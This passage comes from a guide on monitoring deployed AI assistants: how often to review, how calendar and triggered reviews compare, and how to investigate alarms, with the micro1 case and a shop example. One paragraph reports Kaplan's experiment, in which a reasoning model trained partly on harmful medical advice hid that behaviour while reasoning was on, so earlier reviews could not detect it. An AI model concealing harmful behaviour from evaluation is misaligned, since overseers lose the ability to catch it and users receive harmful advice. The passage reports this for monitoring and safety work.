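Suppose a round costs the shop £600 and the pass rate typically moves by one point a week, so *q* is 1. The shop sets κ at £12, so a pass rate estimate that is two points off costs 2² × £12 = £48 a week, because staff repair the wrong thing or leave a fault alone. The best interval is √(1,200 / 12), or ten weeks. Because of the square root, quadrupling the cost of a round would only double the interval, and raising *q* to 4 would halve it.

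The formula holds only if the cost of an error grows with its square and staff can freely adjust repairs to what they learn. The sampling variance of a round must also be small compared with the drift between rounds, because otherwise *P* depends on the interval. With 300 answers, the sampling variance is 3 squared points and ten weeks of drift add 10, so the short formula is a good approximation. Zhang and Esposito's full formula gives 9.6 weeks. If errors cost 25 times as much, the short formula gives two weeks. The drift in that time is smaller than the sampling variance, so the short formula is less accurate, and the full formula gives 1.6 weeks.

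The condition about repairs matters most in practice. Zhang and Esposito show that evaluation has no value if nothing the team learns can change its repairs. At micro1, new findings on the interviewing agent arrived about every two weeks, but the company released changes only three times in five months. Repairs were probably the bottleneck, although the company may instead have been saving up changes for a few large releases. A team limited by repairs would gain more from faster repairs than from more frequent reviews.

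### The five-week estimate

Zhang and Esposito did not calculate a best interval for micro1. They knew that graders cost $7,806 a month, but not the full cost of a round or the value of κ. They asked instead how long a result takes to become too uncertain to reveal a change of size *D*:

*s* = ( *D*² − *P* ) / *q*

For *D*, micro1 used 0.20 standard deviations, the largest shift in the agent's score around any release. Movement that the company's change log didn't explain was about 0.086 standard deviations in a typical week, so *q*, the square of that, is 0.0074. micro1's forecasts imply a *P* of about 0.003. The interval is therefore (0.20² − 0.003) / 0.0074, or about five weeks. After five weeks with no new round and no release, micro1 could no longer tell whether a shift as large as *D* had happened.

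The 95% range for the estimate is 1 to 21 weeks, so micro1 might need to review every week or only two or three times a year. The estimate is therefore of little use even to micro1, and of less use to companies with different agents, release policies and providers. The method is more useful than the number because any team with a series of comparable rounds can use it to estimate its own *q*.

Most of the measured movement fell between logged releases. Letting the score jump freely at all three releases changed the estimate of weekly movement only from 0.075 to 0.086. The largest single shift, 0.34 standard deviations, came between the rounds of 21 May and 1 June, seven weeks after the latest release. Zhang and Esposito can't tell whether someone changed a setting outside the code repository, the provider updated the model without renaming it, or the mix of interviews changed.

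That one step also weakens the assumption of smooth drift. When they let the score jump freely in late May as well, the estimated weekly movement fell to zero, although the data still allowed values up to 0.151. The agent's score seems to have moved in a few steps, with little change in between. (Critical failures moved more gradually.)

If steps arrive at random, uncertainty still grows by *q* a week on average, but that average is a poor description of any single week. If a step comes once every 15 weeks on average, a five-week-old result has a 72% chance of being as accurate as when it was measured and a 28% chance of being wrong by at least one whole step. An estimate of *q* from five months of data also depends on only one or two steps, which explains much of the wide range.

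For sudden faults, a team can use a similar calculation. Suppose a fault appears every *w* weeks on average and costs *L* a week until someone finds it. If each round costs *c* and reliably finds the fault, the best interval between rounds is √(2*cw*/*L*) weeks. With £600 rounds, a fault every 15 weeks and a loss of £500 a week, the best interval is six weeks. But a round of 300 answers reliably finds only large faults, so the shop would need bigger rounds or a CUSUM to find smaller ones.

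### Calendar reviews and triggered reviews

Participants in the workshops that Rao and colleagues analysed asked whether to review on a fixed schedule or in response to events, but did not settle the question. Each approach misses changes that the other can catch.

Reviewing by calendar month can dilute the effect of a release. If a release on 28 April lowers the pass rate by ten points, it affects only three days of the month, and April's average falls by one point. Reviewers will probably not notice the drop until the end of May. Sampling answers separately before and after the release would show it sooner, if there is enough traffic.

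Reviews triggered only by releases miss changes that happen between releases. At micro1, this schedule would have left three months without a review, from the April release to the first July release, and the largest shift of the period came in the middle of that gap. Triggered reviews also depend on someone recognising that an event is important, and a provider may not announce a change.

Changing a setting can matter as much as changing the model. Kaplan trained a small reasoning model on medical advice that was partly harmful. With reasoning on, its answers looked no different from those of a model trained only on correct advice, even when three-quarters of the advice was harmful. With reasoning off, its behaviour shifted steadily as the harmful share grew. A company that turned reasoning off to save money could therefore expose a problem that its earlier reviews could not have found. This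 is an extreme case because the training was deliberately harmful, but it is a good reason to treat a change of settings as a new release.

The best schedule combines regular rounds with extra ones prompted by possible changes. The shop can hold a round every month and add a smaller one after each release, change of settings or announcement from the provider, and whenever the replies to its fixed weekly prompts change. Each extra round is another chance for a false alarm, so the shop should count these rounds when it calculates how often to expect one.

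### What to do after an alarm

An alarm doesn't identify the cause of a decline. It also tends to exaggerate the decline's size, because alarms are most likely in months when bad luck adds to any real fall. Grading a fresh random sample from the same period gives a fairer estimate.

The team should then check the possible causes in this order:

1. **The version record.** Staff compare the entries for the new round and the baseline, which takes minutes and shows where to look first.
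2. **The graders.** They regrade some old answers mixed with new ones, to reveal any change in severity.
3. **The reference answers and rubric.** An expert checks the new failures and a random sample of passes against the original sources.
4. **The input mix.** The team recalculates the score using the baseline's shares of each kind of question.
5. **The system.** The old and new versions answer the same questions, and staff read the answers that got worse.

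The system comes last because testing it takes the most work and depends on the graders and references being sound.

Suppose the shop follows this order after its August alarm. From April to August the pass rate averaged 87.2%, 2.8 points below the baseline. The shop checks its records and finds that a new grader has scored half of the answers since April. Regrading suggests that this grader is two points stricter than the others, which accounts for one point of the fall. Graders also wrongly failed 15 of the 1,500 answers because a reference answer was outdated, which accounts for another point. The input mix hasn't changed. The remaining 0.8 points have a standard error of about 0.9, so they could be due to chance. The shop has no good reason to withdraw its latest release, but it can run the old and new versions side by side to make sure.

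Li's experiments show that a team that checks its automatic judge too lightly can mistake a change in the judge for a change in the system being monitored. The monitoring program used the judge to score the system's new answers and also had it rescore a fixed set of answers that people had already graded. Only a change in the judge can move the scores on the fixed set. With 200 fixed answers and a check after every fifth new answer, the program correctly attributed the change to the judge in all 60 runs in which only the judge had become harsher. With 50 fixed answers and a check after every twentieth new answer, it attributed the change to the system in 48 of the 60 runs, because the alarm for the system went off before the program had collected enough evidence about the judge. Waiting longer before attributing a change to the system reduced these errors.

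A team shouldn't wait for all five checks when customers may be suffering serious harm. One confirmed case of the assistant revealing another customer's balance justifies immediate action, whatever the average score. *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) lists responses to an alarm, including human review, switching to a fallback, and suspending a single feature. The shop could send refund disputes to staff while it investigates, and easily switch back if the alarm proves false.

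Automatic responses are riskier. In *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing*, the damage came from the action the alarms triggered. The paper also notes that limiting false alarms does not limit the damage from reacting to one. A person should therefore confirm the cause before the shop retrains or replaces its assistant.

Once the team has dealt with the cause, it has to restart its cumulative sum, as *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) notes. The textbook chapter on control charts recommends restarting at half the alarm level instead of zero, in case the repair didn't work. If quality is still one standard error too low, this shortens the average wait for the next alarm from ten rounds to about six. It also shortens the average time between false alarms, but only from 465 rounds to 430.
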